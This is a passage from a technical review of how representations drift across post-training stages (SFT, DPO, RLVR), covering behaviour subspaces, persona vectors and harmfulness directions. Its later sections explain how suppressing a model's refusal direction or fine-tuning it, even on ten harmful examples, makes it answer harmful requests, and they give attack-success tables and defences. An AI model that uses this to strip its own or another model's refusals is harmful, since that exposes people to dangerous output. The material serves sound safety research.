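where $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen reference model, and $\beta$ is a constant that controls how closely the two stay together. In the runs that followed SFT, the reference was the SFT model, so nothing in the loss favoured the base model.

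Dividing the squared projection distance by one minus the overlap gives the number of dimensions compared. For both DPO runs on repetition, this number is 25, although the 90 per cent rule gives only nine for the base model. The squared sines of the 25 repetition angles add up to 1 in the "up" run and 2 in the "down" run, and the mean angles are almost exactly 90/25 and 180/25 degrees. The simplest explanation is that nearly all the directions did not change, while one direction in the first run and two in the second ended up at right angles to the base subspace. This would happen if refitting the classifier at each checkpoint replaced one or two of its neurons with others.

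The SFT runs on repetition look similar. Their overlap was 0.69, close to what replacing about seven of the 24 directions would give, whereas tilting every direction by 27.8° would give 0.78. L1 classifiers often choose arbitrarily among neurons that carry similar information, so some of these replacements might occur without any training. Fitting the classifier separately to two halves of the base model's data would show how many. The reported total of 26 distinct neurons across all repetition checkpoints can't be right, because two 24-dimensional subspaces of a 26-dimensional space must share at least 22 dimensions, which would keep the overlap above 0.91.

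The sycophancy comparison is more trustworthy. The total across checkpoints is 92 neurons, the same as in the base model alone, so the set of selected neurons apparently stayed fixed. The subspaces have 28 or 29 dimensions, and random subspaces of that size would overlap by about 0.3. SFT's overlaps of 0.77 and 0.80 therefore indicate that the subspaces did move, but only partly.

DPO's drift on sycophancy may be even smaller than the table suggests. After six of the 60 training steps, the "up" and "down" runs had the same overlap, 0.9498, and the same probability of sycophancy, 0.3550. The runs had opposite goals and the learning rate was still warming up, so the measurement probably caused most of this early loss of overlap. Over the remaining 54 steps, the overlap fell by only about 0.01 in each run.

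### Why separation can survive a tilt

Overlap compares subspaces without asking whether the old one still distinguishes the behaviour. Anchored Fisher retention does ask this, using the class separation $G$ defined earlier:

$$R_{0\to t} = \frac{G^{0\to t}}{G(t) + \varepsilon}.$$

The numerator is the separation at checkpoint $t$ within the base model's subspace, the denominator is the separation within the checkpoint's own subspace, and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. A value near 1 means the base subspace separates the classes about as well as the checkpoint's own.

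Retention can stay high under a large tilt when most of the separation lies along a direction that hasn't moved. Suppose the base subspace contains axes A and B, and the tuned subspace contains A and C. In the tuned model, sycophantic and truthful replies are 4 standard deviations apart along A, 1 apart along C and not separated along B. If the axes are independent, $G$ is $16 + 1 = 17$ in the tuned subspace and 16 in the base subspace. Retention is 0.94, although the overlap is 0.5 and the mean angle is 45°.

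Training can rotate much of the subspace without disturbing the direction that separates the classes, because principal component analysis finds the directions of greatest variation whether or not they relate to the behaviour. For sycophancy in base Llama-3.1-8B, the main direction of variation had a cosine of at most 0.18 with the classifier's direction. Retention can even exceed 1, as it did for DPO on repetition, where the base subspace separated the classes better than the refitted one.

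Wang and colleagues take retention far below 1 as the sign that a behaviour has moved to a new subspace. After SFT alone, retention was between 0.81 and 0.97. By that standard, "rewriting" is too strong a word, because the base subspace still held most of the information that distinguished the behaviour.

An old classifier can still fail when retention is high, as in the earlier example where both classes shifted together. Wang and colleagues illustrate the problem by running four pairs of truthful and sycophantic answers through several checkpoints. After SFT towards sycophancy, the activations for both kinds of answer moved away from the region where the base model represents sycophancy, even though the preference for sycophantic answers could increase. Someone measuring only along the base model's axis could conclude that the model had become less sycophantic.

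### Whether the behavioural changes were equal

To show that DPO preserves the subspace better, we should compare behavioural changes of similar size, which these runs don't provide. The probability of a sycophantic reply was about 0.355 near the start of DPO. DPO raised it to 0.370 or lowered it to 0.342, while SFT raised it to 0.886. DPO's effect on repetition wasn't consistently in the intended direction. The rate of repeated three-character sequences was 0.403 after training for more repetition and 0.434 after training for less.

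The amount of training differed too. SFT used a learning rate of $10^{-5}$ for 100 to 600 steps, and DPO used $5\times10^{-7}$ for 60 steps, with the same batch size. The optimiser, AdamW, moves a weight by roughly the learning rate at each step, so SFT could move the weights between 33 and 200 times as far as DPO. That alone might account for the difference in drift.

In the "up" runs on sycophancy, SFT lost 0.43 units of overlap per unit of change in probability. DPO lost 0.76, even counting only the steps after the sixth. A ratio based on such a small behavioural change is unreliable, but it shows how easily the ranking could reverse. A better comparison would match each DPO run with the SFT checkpoint that had changed the behaviour by the same amount. The SFT run on sycophancy has a checkpoint from as early as step 12, but even by then the behaviour may have changed too much for a match.

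Some of the drift in the sycophancy runs may also reflect memorised text, because the training data come from the same 3,480 pairs as the texts used to measure drift. The "down" SFT run went through the training data about 13 times. Afterwards, its perplexity on the truthful replies was 1.28, which corresponds to a typical probability of 78 per cent for each correct token.

DPO had much larger effects when it started from an SFT checkpoint, and these runs give mixed evidence for reweighting. On repetition, DPO lowered the probability of the behaviour from 0.920 to 0.596, and the subspace overlap with the base model fell by 0.107, more than in either run that started from the base model. On sycophancy, perplexity on truthful replies rose from 11.7 to 1,485 in the "up" run (misprinted as 1.48 in the main results table), but the overlap fell by only 0.05. The sycophancy result fits reweighting,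 because truthful replies became very unlikely with little further movement of the subspace.

The study offers less support for reweighting as an explanation of what DPO did to the base model. If DPO reweighted a subspace that stayed in place, occupancy or readout should have changed. Wang and colleagues measured both and found that these changes were also usually modest. They acknowledge that their results support a conserved subspace more directly than any particular explanation of why the behaviour changed.

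### Whether DPO can stand for reinforcement learning

All of the study's "reward" runs used DPO, including some whose files are labelled "RL". The model therefore learned from fixed pairs of responses, not from its own attempts as in reinforcement learning.

DPO also had an unusually narrow task on the repetition data. The researchers made each non-repetitive response by keeping the repetitive one up to the end of the first repeated unit and having another model continue from there. Both responses in a pair therefore begin with the same text, and its probability cancels out of the DPO loss. SFT trains on this opening too, so the model also learns the topics and style of the data.

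Unlike plain SFT, DPO also discourages departures from the starting point, through its reference model. Comparing SFT, KL-regularised SFT and RLVR on alignment tests can help separate the effect of such a penalty from that of the training method. The crosscoder results in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* give some support for the same ordering with actual reinforcement learning.

### Rotated weights and recovered ability

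Another line of work applies reinforcement learning after SFT and examines the weights. *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (Jin, Luan and colleagues, 2025) trained Llama-3.2-11B and Qwen-2.5-7B to combine the numbers on four cards into 24. Jacks, queens and kings counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in an out-of-distribution (OOD) test. For a one, a three, a king and a six, the training answer is $(10\times3)-(6\div1)$, and the test answer is $(6\times(13-1))\div3$.

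Accuracy on the original rules kept rising during SFT, while accuracy on the changed rules peaked early and then declined. In the earlier draft *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage*, Jin and colleagues report that Llama's OOD accuracy fell from 17.5 to 9.0 per cent and recovered to 15.4 after reinforcement learning. On 234 test hands, that is 41, 21 and 36 correct answers. Qwen's correct answers fell from 46 to 40 and returned to 46, a difference small enough to be chance. The two papers share a first author and use the same card game, so they are not independent confirmation.

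The recovery also occurs on broader tests. SFT on a public set of reasoning examples lowered Qwen-2.5-7B's average on six other benchmarks from 55.3 to 51.1, and reinforcement learning on mathematics then raised it to 54.6. Jin and colleagues suggest that SFT penalises correct solutions that are not in the training data, whereas reinforcement learning rewards any answer that passes the check.

Recovery depends on the SFT checkpoint from which reinforcement learning starts. In the main Llama experiment, reinforcement learning helped only when it started between about checkpoints 420 and 1,200. In a Qwen experiment with a different algorithm, it raised OOD accuracy from 14.1 to 19.7 per cent when starting from checkpoint 800, but lowered it from 18.0 to 8.6 per cent when starting from checkpoint 1,300.

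To find out which weight changes mattered, the researchers combined parts of two checkpoints. With a weight matrix written as $U\Sigma V^\top$, they kept the singular values from the end of SFT and restored the singular vectors from the early OOD peak:

$$W_{\text{mixed}} = U_{\text{early}}\,\Sigma_{\text{late}}\,V_{\text{early}}^\top.$$

In Llama, restoring some of the earlier singular vectors brought back out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy, but restoring many of them undid what the model had learned about the original game. Restoring the singular values alone had almost no effect. Restoring the earlier singular vectors after reinforcement learning made Llama worse at both versions of the game. Qwen's OOD accuracy was much less sensitive to these swaps.

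This is causal evidence that the weight changes affect performance, but it is weaker evidence about rotation than it appears to be. The singular values had barely changed, so restoring the old singular vectors almost restores the old matrix. Nearly any small update would also look like rotation, because a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns has 16.8 million entries but only 4,096 singular values. For a small random change, changes in the singular values account on average for 1/4,096 of its squared size, and nearly all the rest changes the singular vectors.

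A test during training is more informative. Jin and colleagues removed the part of each SFT update that would affect the leading singular directions:

$$\widetilde{G}_\perp = (I-U_kU_k^\top)\,G\,(I-V_kV_k^\top).$$

Here $G$ is the gradient, and $U_k$ and $V_k$ hold the top $k$ singular vectors. Over the last five checkpoints, this protection raised average OOD accuracy from 5.7 to 8.5 per cent, a gain of six or seven correct answers out of 234. Accuracy on the original game rose from 69 to 71 per cent. At checkpoint 1,100, the protected model did slightly worse on the OOD test. Jin and colleagues call the method preliminary and say their experiments do not provide a complete causal theory.

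Recovery doesn't seem to come from reversing the rotation. Ordinary SFT rotated the top 256 input directions by 0.84° from the base model, while protected SFT did not measurably rotate them. After reinforcement learning, the angle was 0.98° in both cases. In a two-dimensional plot of hidden states, the final model was also further from the early OOD peak than the model at the end of SFT was. This agrees with Wang and colleagues' result for DPO after SFT. A model can regain an ability without returning to its earlier representation, so its distance from an old checkpoint is a poor measure of how much ability it lacks.

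### When RLVR changes more than SFT

*On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (October 2026) found the opposite ordering in a model's language, which RLVR on novel tasks changed more than SFT did. Wang and colleagues' results don't rule this out, because their DPO runs used little training and barely changed the base model's behaviour. A novel task may require much larger changes, especially if the model rarely succeeds at first.

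SFT also specifies the wording of each answer, so examples in ordinary English directly train the model to keep writing ordinary English. RLVR may check only the final number or whether a program runs. Unless a penalty limits changes in wording, odd phrasing that appears in successful attempts can become more common, and the model then trains on its own increasingly odd text.

The measurements also differ, because Wang and colleagues compare how models represent the same fixed responses, whereas language drift concerns the text a model produces. If training raises the probability of an unusual word from 1 to 20 per cent at each position, the expected number of such words in a 100-word answer rises from one to 20. A change in the readout could cause this with little movement in the subspace for repetition or sycophancy. Conversely, SFT could rotate that subspace while the model's vocabulary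 stayed much the same.

The effect of reinforcement learning also depends on the starting model. Some reinforcement-learning checkpoints are nearly unchanged from their starting points, but when Jin and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to Qwen-2.5-7B without any SFT first, its score on a safety benchmark fell from 74.5 to 6.5 after 400 steps. Its score on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, fell from 33.9 to 15.2. The mathematics score alone would not have revealed these losses, because it rose slightly, from 52.0 to 53.1 on a set of competition problems.

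## Following one model from pretraining through each post-training stage

Most developers release only a base model and a finished instruct model, so any drift between the two is the combined effect of every stage in between. For OLMo-2-7B, the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) publishes the base model and the checkpoints after SFT, DPO and RLVR. It also publishes checkpoints after the same three stages for its Tülu 3 models, which start from Llama. Researchers can run the same test on every checkpoint and see at which stage the result changes.

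Angles need more careful interpretation than test scores, because a later stage can reverse an earlier stage's rotation. If a direction turns by 30° in SFT and by another 30° in DPO, it may end up anywhere from 0° to 60° from where it began.

### What changes along with the objective

Each stage changes the training objective, the data and the starting point, so knowing the stage at which a representation changed doesn't show which of these caused it. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) follows Ai2's recipe for OLMo-2-1B, which uses 866,138 examples for SFT and 378,301 pairs of responses for DPO. Ai2 built those pairs around its own SFT model, so the DPO data also depend on the previous stage.

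A stage can also involve more training than its name indicates. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) describes the training of OLMo-3-7B, which has a "Think" version for explicit reasoning and an "Instruct" version for conversation. SFT for Think uses about 2.3 million synthetic reasoning traces. SFT for Instruct starts from the Think SFT model and adds about 2.2 million examples without such traces. The Instruct SFT checkpoint therefore differs from the base model by two rounds of SFT on very different data.

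To test how much the data matter, Laubrock kept the training objective fixed. All the runs applied SFT to the OLMo-2-7B base model, using the same 20,000 conversations. Some runs also included 1,994 judgments of whether a German news article came from a person or an AI, with correct, random or deliberately misleading labels.

The correctly labelled judgments made up only 9 per cent of the examples. They improved the model's judgments of newspaper articles and textbook summaries, but on chat messages they made it rate human writing as more AI-like than AI writing. A probe trained on news in the base model makes the same mistake on chats, so the model had probably learned cues that are reliable for news but misleading elsewhere. A small change in data can therefore reverse the effect of an SFT stage, and stage-by-stage results reflect Ai2's recipe as much as SFT or DPO.

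### RankMe and the number of dimensions in use

Cosines and principal angles compare two checkpoints. RankMe describes a single checkpoint, by estimating how many dimensions its activations effectively use:

$$\mathrm{RankMe} = \exp\Big(-\sum_{i=1}^{d} p_i \ln p_i\Big).$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of the total variance along the $i$-th principal direction. If four directions hold 25 per cent each, RankMe is 4. If one holds 70 per cent and the other three hold 10 per cent each, RankMe is 2.6. Rotating all the activations or multiplying them by a constant leaves the value unchanged.

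In *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) computed RankMe from the last layer's activation at the last token of each text. During the pretraining of OLMo and Pythia (another family of open models), RankMe fell, then grew two- to threefold, then fell again, while the training loss declined almost steadily. In Tülu-3.1-8B, RankMe rose throughout SFT and DPO and fell throughout RLVR.

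The researchers suggest that the number of dimensions in use rises during DPO because DPO's loss has the same form as the contrastive losses used for image models. Those losses train a network to tell a matching example from a non-matching one, and they also tend to raise the number of dimensions in use.

They connect the fall during RLVR to a loss of variety in the model's answers, which they measure with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. On a set of competition mathematics problems, the model after 2,400 steps of RLVR scored higher than the DPO model it started from at pass@16 but lower at pass@256.

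Suppose model A has a 2 per cent chance of solving any problem on each attempt, while model B has a 30 per cent chance on six problems in ten and no chance on the rest. Model B would be expected to solve more problems with one attempt at each, but model A would overtake it given enough attempts.

| | pass@16 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 28% | 99% |
| Model B | 60% | 60% |

RLVR may similarly have made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve, at the cost of rare solutions to others.

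The link with RankMe is much less certain. It rests on one sequence of stages in which RankMe rose twice and then fell, and many other quantities could follow that pattern. RLVR also trains only on problems with checkable answers, and this narrower range of text might reduce RankMe regardless of the training objective. Li and colleagues call their findings primarily correlational. A stronger test would be to keep RankMe from falling during RLVR and see whether pass@256 still dropped.

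RankMe can also miss changes that matter. When the same study removed the ten directions of greatest variance from OLMo-2-7B, accuracy on SciQ, a multiple-choice science test, fell only from 0.970 to 0.966. Keeping only those ten directions cut accuracy to 0.155. The information the model needs for this test evidently lies in directions with less variance, to which RankMe gives little weight. Adding a direction with 0.01 per cent of the variance changes RankMe by at most 0.1 per cent.

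RankMe also does not measure which directions the dimensions point in. It rose during both SFT and DPO, but when Wang and colleagues applied each method to the same base model, DPO moved a behaviour's subspace much less than SFT did.

### Recall and probe accuracy in OLMo-2-7B

*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) compares a model's answers with what a probe can read from its activations. Each prompt pairs several names with tasks, such as "Lena: sweep" and "Omar: paint", then adds distracting text and ends with "The task for Lena is:". The model fails if it gives another task a higher score than "sweep". The probe predicts Lena's task from the activation at the last token.

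The table shows their recall results next to Laubrock's results for the same four checkpoints on textbook summaries. Laubrock's measure, $d'$, is 0 if the model can't distinguish AI text from human text and negative if the model ranks the human texts as more AI-like.

| OLMo-2-7B checkpoint | Recall failures in 400 | Authorship $d'$ |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 194 | −0.12 |
| After SFT | 58 | −0.50 |
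| After DPO | 49 | −0.46 |
| After RLVR | 48 | −0.44 |

Nearly all the change came with SFT, which made the model better at one task and worse at the other. The drop from 58 failures to 49 is small enough to be chance. The authorship result is less general than the recall result. On chat messages, OLMo-2-7B's judgments improved slightly over post-training, and in one OLMo 3 line they worsened only at DPO.

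Probe accuracy on the recall task rose from 0.787 to 0.953 at SFT and then levelled off, so behaviour and representation changed at the same stage. The model's own accuracy rose by 34 percentage points and the probe's by 17. SFT may therefore have taught the model to use information already available in the base model, as well as making that information easier to read, although the probe had less room to improve.

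Later stages can change what a model learned in SFT. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) tracked unintended habits from SFT through the later Tülu 3 checkpoints. Most persisted, some grew stronger and some weaker, and the researchers found no simple rule to predict how each would change.

### When recall falls and the probe does not

Ai2 also trained a version of OLMo-3-7B with reinforcement learning on code, starting directly from the base model. Ravulapalli and Chadha tested it with ten name–task pairs per prompt. Over 2,400 training steps, recall fell from 0.590 to 0.510, while a probe's accuracy on held-out prompts showed no trend.

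If the readout changes, the right task can remain easy to read from the activations while later layers give a competing task a slightly higher score. A probe fitted afresh at each checkpoint would miss this change. It would also miss a rotation of the activations, because refitting lets it find the information wherever it has moved. Steady probe accuracy therefore shows that the information is still available, but the activations may have drifted a long way.

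The evidence for this case is thin. Recall fell from 177 correct answers to 153 on 300 prompts, a drop of about two standard errors. With only five usable checkpoints in the run, a rank correlation reaches the usual 5 per cent threshold only if accuracy moves in the same direction at every step, so the test could easily miss a real decline.

Another analysis in the same paper, also of reinforcement learning on code, did detect one. Judging by its $p$-values, it used seven checkpoints. A probe refitted at each checkpoint fell in accuracy from 0.864 to 0.792, and a probe fitted once on the base model fell to 0.714. So the information became somewhat harder to read during training, and the old probe also became a worse match for the new activations. Ravulapalli and Chadha have not released the raw data behind these post-training results, so nobody else can yet reconcile the two analyses.

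The gap between probes and answers was wider in Laubrock's authorship test. On textbook summaries, probes reached a median $d'$ of 3.70 across models, while the models' own answers often scored near zero or below. But a classifier that used only word frequencies did about as well as the probes. Good probe accuracy may therefore show only that the activations preserve the text's wording, not that the model has worked out who wrote it.

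A probe can outperform a model's answers even when the model loses no information before its output. Ravulapalli and Chadha give an example in which answer A always scores 0, while answer B scores −1 when B is right and −2 when A is right. The model always chooses A, so it is wrong whenever B is right, but anyone could still tell the right answer from B's score.

They tested this possibility on the final pretraining checkpoint of Pythia-1.4B. On questions the model got wrong, a classifier that saw only the scores of the candidate answers did about as well as one that saw the full final activation. A small shift in the scores can therefore change the model's answer, even though both the activation and the scores still contain the right answer.

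### Directions that turn and still work

Representations can also keep changing during pretraining while performance barely changes. In *Subspace Chronicles*, Müller-Eberstein, van der Goot and colleagues (2023) followed five BERT pretraining runs over 2 million steps. They fitted linear probes for nine language tasks, such as labelling parts of speech, and treated each probe as a subspace so that they could measure how far it rotated from one checkpoint to the next.

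Between steps 1,000 and 10,000, when accuracy rose fastest, the subspaces turned by about 45° from checkpoint to checkpoint. At the end of training they still turned by 5° to 20°, although accuracy on several tasks had long been nearly flat. The number of bits the probes needed to encode the labels also kept falling, so the information was still becoming easier to extract. Some of the late rotation may come from refitting the probes.

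A direction can rotate during training and still influence the model. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) studied directions associated with four character traits in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*: evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous. To find the evil direction, they gave OLMo-3-7B checkpoints a description of either a malicious or a harmless person called Alex, then had the model continue a story in which Alex finds a neighbour's wallet. Another model discarded continuations that were incoherent or out of character. The persona vector $v$ is the difference between the average activations for the two kinds of continuation.

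They then steered a model by adding the vector to its activation $h$ at one layer:

$$h \leftarrow h + c\,\mu\,\frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the average length of that model's activations at the layer, and $c$ sets the strength. This scaling makes the pushes comparable between checkpoints whose activations differ in length.

The first usable vectors appeared after 0.22 per cent of pretraining. The text generated by earlier checkpoints was too poor for the method to work, so the directions may have formed even earlier. Vectors from early in pretraining also steered the finished OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, and vectors from later checkpoints generally steered it more strongly.

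The earliest vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the corresponding vectors at the end of pretraining. Steering with an early vector is a lenient test of whether its direction has lasted, because the vector's component along the later direction may be enough to change the text if the rest has little effect.

Post-training weakened the effect of the impoliteness vector during SFT, probably because the example responses are polite. The effects of the evil and sycophancy vectors weakened during DPO, and RLVR weakened them only slightly more. Moskvoretskii and colleagues attribute the DPO result to preference data that favour harmless responses, which would explain why these traits changed at a different stage from recall. A weaker effect could mean that the trait's direction has turned or that later layers respond to it less, and the steering experiment doesn't show which.

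Persistence also varies between models. In Apertus-8B, vectors for evil extracted before the model had trained on 13 trillion tokens had almost no effect on the instruct version. Early vectors for impoliteness and sycophancy had more effect.

### Harmfulness directions across 39 checkpoints

In an exploratory study, Maruyama and Pace found that harm directions from very early in training did not last. They computed the direction from harmless to harmful prompts at layer 15 for seven kinds of harm, including violence, financial crime and privacy violations. They repeated this at 39 checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B, from random initial weights to the final instruct model.

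The checkpoints fell into three groups based on the cosine similarity of their directions: the earlier part of pretraining, the end of pretraining, and all the post-trained models. The direction changed especially sharply between the base model and SFT, while the SFT, DPO and final models had similar directions. Uneven spacing between checkpoints may exaggerate some of the boundaries between groups.

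All seven kinds of harm followed nearly the same pattern, so much of the turn at SFT may be a general change in the activations that has little to do with harm. Someone monitoring only one harmfulness direction would see a large change and could easily mistake it for one specific to harm.

Directions from steps 1,000 and 10,000 separated harmful from harmless prompts throughout pretraining but did much worse after post-training. Those from about step 80,000 onwards still worked after post-training. In steering tests on the instruct model, late pretraining directions modestly changed how often it refused requests, and directions from the post-trained checkpoints had a much larger effect.

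The earliest directions may have captured the prompts' vocabulary more than their harmfulness. Even with random weights, the direction ranked a harmful prompt above a harmless one about 90 per cent of the time. When the researchers had another model rewrite the test prompts in different words, this fell to between 60 and 80 per cent at early checkpoints. The persona method is less prone to this problem because it uses only text in which the model has already expressed the trait, which may be why its early vectors lasted better.

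### Instruction vectors in the base model

Persona and harmfulness vectors transfer from base models to their descendants. In *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) also tried transferring function vectors in the reverse direction, from descendants to base models. These vectors can make a model perform a task without being told what it is.

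To build a function vector for naming capital cities, the researchers record the average output of every attention head when the model reads an instruction such as "Map a country to its capital city". They insert these averages one head at a time while the model reads an irrelevant text, and measure how much each raises the probability of the right capital. The function vector is the sum of the average outputs of the 20 heads that raise this probability most. To test it, the researchers give the model only "Egypt", add the vector a third of the way through the layers, and check whether the model answers "Cairo".

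Across about 50 simple tasks, vectors derived from instructions raised accuracy from below 20 per cent to above 50 per cent in the best models. They worked much better in post-trained models than in most base models. When Davidson and colleagues added vectors from post-trained models to the corresponding base models, three of the base models came close to the accuracy of their tuned versions. The later layers of those base models could already do the task when given the right vector, so post-training seems to have improved the earlier step of turning an instruction into that vector.

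The transfer had little or slightly negative effect in the Llama-3.2 models, though the 3-billion-parameter base model already produced effective instruction vectors of its own. Base models can't use everything that post-training adds. When Du and colleagues pasted whole activations from an instruct model into its base, the transfer often failed, and the backtracking direction from a reasoning model had no effect in its base model. A function vector is a simpler signal for a simple task, so it probably depends less on what post-training adds.

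In OLMo-2-7B, instruction vectors became more effective after SFT and again after DPO, and changed little after RLVR.

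## The refusal direction after further fine-tuning

Companies and hobbyists often fine-tune an instruct model again on their own data, for example to improve its reasoning or medical knowledge. This can weaken the model's refusal of harmful requests even when the new data contain nothing harmful. Refusal depends partly on a direction in the residual stream, so fine-tuning may weaken refusal by moving this direction.

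Researchers estimate the refusal direction from average activations, as they do for truth. For a set $H$ of harmful requests and a set $B$ of harmless ones, with $x^{(\ell)}(s)$ the activation at layer $\ell$, usually at the last token of request $s$, the direction is

$$r^{(\ell)} = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{s \in H} x^{(\ell)}(s) - \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{s \in B} x^{(\ell)}(s).$$

Each layer and token position gives a different candidate refusal direction. Many studies keep the one that affects behaviour most. Adding it should make the model refuse harmless requests, and suppressing it should stop the model from refusing harmful ones.

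### Truthfulness carries over better than refusal

Du and colleagues compared directions for truthfulness and refusal in the base Llama-3.1-8B model, an SFT version and Meta's instruct version. The truthfulness directions were very similar in all three models. A probe fitted to the base model on five sets of statements classified a sixth set in the instruct model with 81 to 99 per cent accuracy, always within 4 percentage points of a probe fitted to the instruct model. The base model's direction also switched the instruct model's answers between "true" and "false" about as well as the instruct model's own.

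The base model's refusal direction had a very low cosine similarity with those of both tuned models. Its effect on their refusal rates was mixed:

| Requests and intervention | SFT model refuses | Instruct model refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, none | 99% | 98% |
| Harmful, own direction suppressed | 79% | 1% |
| Harmful, base direction suppressed | 99% | 95% |
| Harmless, none | 1% | 0% |
| Harmless, own direction added | 100% | 100% |
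| Harmless, base direction added | 85% | 8% |

In the instruct model, the base direction has almost no effect. The SFT results are less clear. Suppressing the base direction doesn't reduce refusal, but suppressing the model's own direction doesn't reduce it much either. Adding the base direction makes the SFT model refuse 85 per cent of harmless requests, so the direction kept some of its function.

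The SFT model's direction worked much better in the instruct model, where suppressing it reduced refusal of harmful requests to 36 per cent and adding it raised refusal of harmless ones to 98 per cent. Different developers trained the two models from the same base, so refusal in both probably builds partly on representations from that base.

During pretraining, representing whether a statement is true often helps a model predict text, but refusing requests rarely does. The base model refused only 21 per cent of the harmful requests. A large turn in the refusal direction during the first post-training is therefore unsurprising, and it fits Maruyama and Pace's finding that harmfulness directions changed sharply at SFT. Further fine-tuning differs because the model already has a working refusal direction, which training could damage.

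### Drift in the first epoch

In *Anchoring Refusal Direction*, Du, Fan and colleagues (2025) tracked the refusal direction while fine-tuning the chat versions of Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2-7B. They trained with LoRA for ten epochs (passes through the data) on 6,659 worked reasoning problems and 10,000 general dialogue examples. At successive checkpoints, they re-estimated the direction at every layer and calculated its cosine similarity with the original.

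The refusal direction drifted in all three models, most sharply in the first epoch. The paper plots the cosines layer by layer and calls the drift significant, but doesn't state a typical value. In the Llama models, drift grew with depth, while in Qwen2 it was greatest in the middle layers and still strong near the output. The team attributes the sharp drift in the first epoch to high initial training loss, which produces large weight updates.

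To test whether drift causes the loss of refusal, they added a penalty to the training loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}\sum_{\ell}\sum_{j}\big|\,r^{(\ell)\top}x_{j,t}^{(\ell)} - r^{(\ell)\top}x_{j,0}^{(\ell)}\,\big|.$$

Here $r^{(\ell)}$ is the original direction scaled to length 1, $x_{j,0}^{(\ell)}$ is the activation at token $j$ of a training response before fine-tuning, and $x_{j,t}^{(\ell)}$ is the activation at step $t$. The penalty discourages each token's activation from moving along the direction but doesn't restrict other movement. A light penalty uses an $\alpha$ of 0.1 or 0.2, and a strong one uses 1 or 2. Because a strong penalty throughout training hurt performance on the reasoning task, the team also tried applying it only in the early epochs.

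The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded, averaged over six sets of harmful requests, some plain and some disguised.

| Training | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 6% | 6% | 19% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 61% | 71% | 69% |
| Light penalty throughout | 29% | 63% | 36% |
| Strong penalty early | 20% | 38% | 34% |
| Strong penalty early, plus 1,000 safety examples | 13% | 9% | 18% |

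The penalty moved the cosines closer to 1 and preserved much of the refusal. Accuracy on the reasoning task stayed within one point of ordinary fine-tuning, so the models hadn't simply learned less. But with the penalty and no safety examples, attacks on Llama-3 still succeeded 38 per cent of the time. On Llama-2, the safety examples alone reduced attack success to 35 per cent, so the penalty added a clear benefit. The paper doesn't report results with the safety examples alone for the other two models.

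This is reasonable evidence that movement along the original direction contributes to the loss, but weaker evidence about rotation, which the penalty doesn't control directly. Suppose the averages for harmful and harmless requests differ by 4 units along axis A, and training moves the harmful average 3 units along a perpendicular axis B. The penalty is zero, but the new difference is $(4, 3)$, which has a cosine of 0.8 with the original. A control that penalised movement along random directions would help show how much of the benefit is specific to refusal.

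### A refusal region with several dimensions

Asif and Amiri treat refusal as a cone in activation space. If $b_1, \ldots, b_k$ are perpendicular directions associated with refusal, the cone contains every combination

$$\alpha_1 b_1 + \cdots + \alpha_k b_k, \qquad \alpha_j \ge 0.$$

With one direction, the cone is a ray. With two, it is a quarter of a plane.

In one study, after Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was fine-tuned on only ten harmful examples, its activations for harmful requests had a smaller component in the original refusal subspace, the re-estimated subspace tilted away from the original, and attacks succeeded more often. A larger share of each task update also fell inside the refusal subspace. For comparison, a random update in 4,096 dimensions would have about 3 per cent of its length in a four-dimensional subspace.

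All these quantities moved steadily with training, so their close match within one run doesn't show that one caused another. Two of the measures, the length of an activation's projection onto the subspace and its cosine with that projection, also ignore sign. An activation that moves from 3 to −3 along $b_1$ leaves the cone, but only its individual coordinates would show this, because both measures stay the same.

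RefusalGuard, their proposed method, freezes the model's weights and learns small edits to its hidden states. It penalises the part of each edit that lies in the refusal subspace:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{geom}} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert P_{\text{ref}}(\tilde{h} - h)\rVert^2.$$

Here $h$ and $\tilde{h}$ are the hidden state before and after the edit, and $P_{\text{ref}}$ projects onto the refusal subspace. After training on the ten harmful examples with ordinary LoRA, 69 to 75 per cent of attacks on the Llama model succeeded, depending on the benchmark, compared with at most 2 per cent with RefusalGuard. Unconstrained edits to the hidden states also weakened refusal, which suggests that the penalty matters more than the switch away from LoRA.

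The protection lowered accuracy on school mathematics, which was 67 per cent with RefusalGuard and 76 per cent with LoRA. The ten-example test also favours the method, because those examples train the model to comply with harmful requests, and blocking changes in the refusal subspace prevents much of that learning.

### Length, angle and causal role

Preserving the refusal direction may keep a model safe, or it may only keep the original model's behaviour, including its failures. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) separated these possibilities in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*. They fine-tuned the instruct versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on code, German summarisation and science questions, one task after another.

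Some runs mixed in 500 stored examples, 350 of them harmful requests with refusals and 150 benign requests with helpful answers. In supervised replay, the model trained on the responses in these examples, while in distillation it trained to match the original model's logits on the same text.

After the last task, the researchers measured the refusal direction's length and its cosine similarity to the original direction. The length reflects the gap between the model's average activations on harmful and harmless prompts. They also suppressed each model's own refusal direction and measured how many of its refusals disappeared, to see how much refusal still depended on that direction.

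| Model and training | Harmful requests answered | Cosine | Length | Refusals removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, original | 52.1% | 1.000 | 2.89 | 42% |
| No replay | 69.6% | 0.737 | 2.08 | −29% |
| Supervised replay | 1.0% | 0.718 | 2.44 | 19% |
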